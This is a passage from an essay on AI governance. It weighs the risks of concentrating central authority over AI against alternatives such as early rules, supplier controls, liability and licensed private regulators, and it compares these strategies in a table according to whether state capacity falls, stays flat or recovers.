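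The history of dangerous technology partly supports them. Powerful governments built the largest arsenals of nuclear and biological weapons, often in secret, and public scrutiny was one of the few restraints on them. Emergency powers can also outlast their purpose, since a time limit protects people only if someone is still strong enough to enforce it. For centuries the Roman Republic gave dictators almost unlimited power for no more than six months, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

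Defenders of central authority reply that refusing to concentrate power can also end in tyranny or disaster. If governments don't control the most advanced AI, a few companies will, and voters can't remove their executives. People killed in a catastrophe would lose their liberties too. And some central powers are narrow, such as the power to inspect a few dozen data centres, which doesn't require reading anyone's messages.

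This reply is convincing for narrow powers over a few facilities but much less so for general surveillance or a worldwide monopoly on AI. The important question is whether people could take the power back after a mistake, so Cremer and Kemp's worry is most serious where courts, legislatures and the press are already losing their independence. Deadlock or disorder may also make a strong central authority look most attractive in those places.

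### Choosing without knowing the trend

A government can't be sure whether its capacity will fall, stay flat or recover over the next decade, but it can compare how each strategy would do in each case.

| Strategy | If capacity falls | If capacity stays flat | If capacity recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, simple rules | Very useful, if courts can still enforce them | Useful until the technology outgrows them | Useful, but legislators should replace them later |
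| Slowing the technology | Avoids some harm, but later decisions will be worse | Helps only if research makes the task easier | Most useful |
| Control through suppliers | Useful while a few agencies stay competent | Useful for some years | Gives reform time to work |
| Liability and insurance | Useful for ordinary harms, if courts stay independent | Useful for ordinary harms | Useful for ordinary harms |
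| Licensed private regulators | Risky, because nobody may check them | Useful with a small expert supervisor | Useful |
| Strong central authority | Dangerous | Risky, unless its powers are narrow | Safer, but less necessary |

Early rules, control through suppliers and liability help in all three cases, though each leaves gaps. Liability does little about the worst disasters, and supplier controls address some of them, but only for a limited time. Delay is useful mainly alongside reform. Regulatory markets need a small group of capable officials whose jobs are secure, so a government should establish that group before it issues licences.

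Agencies take longer to build than to break, so a government that fears decline should protect its existing specialists before it designs a better system. For example, it could give an AI testing centre a legal basis and several years of funding. The country would lose little by doing this if capacity recovered, and would still have people who can understand a developer's safety report if capacity fell.

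Governments can also avoid commitments that a weaker successor couldn't undo. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) uses the term "retained option value" to mean that an institution still has a practical alternative after choosing a technology. A ministry may be legally free to leave its AI supplier but unable to do so without rewriting its software, moving its data and retraining its staff. Tran found that published national indicators barely measure whether institutions could leave in practice. A ministry can test this by moving one minor service to another supplier, or by running that service without AI for a week.
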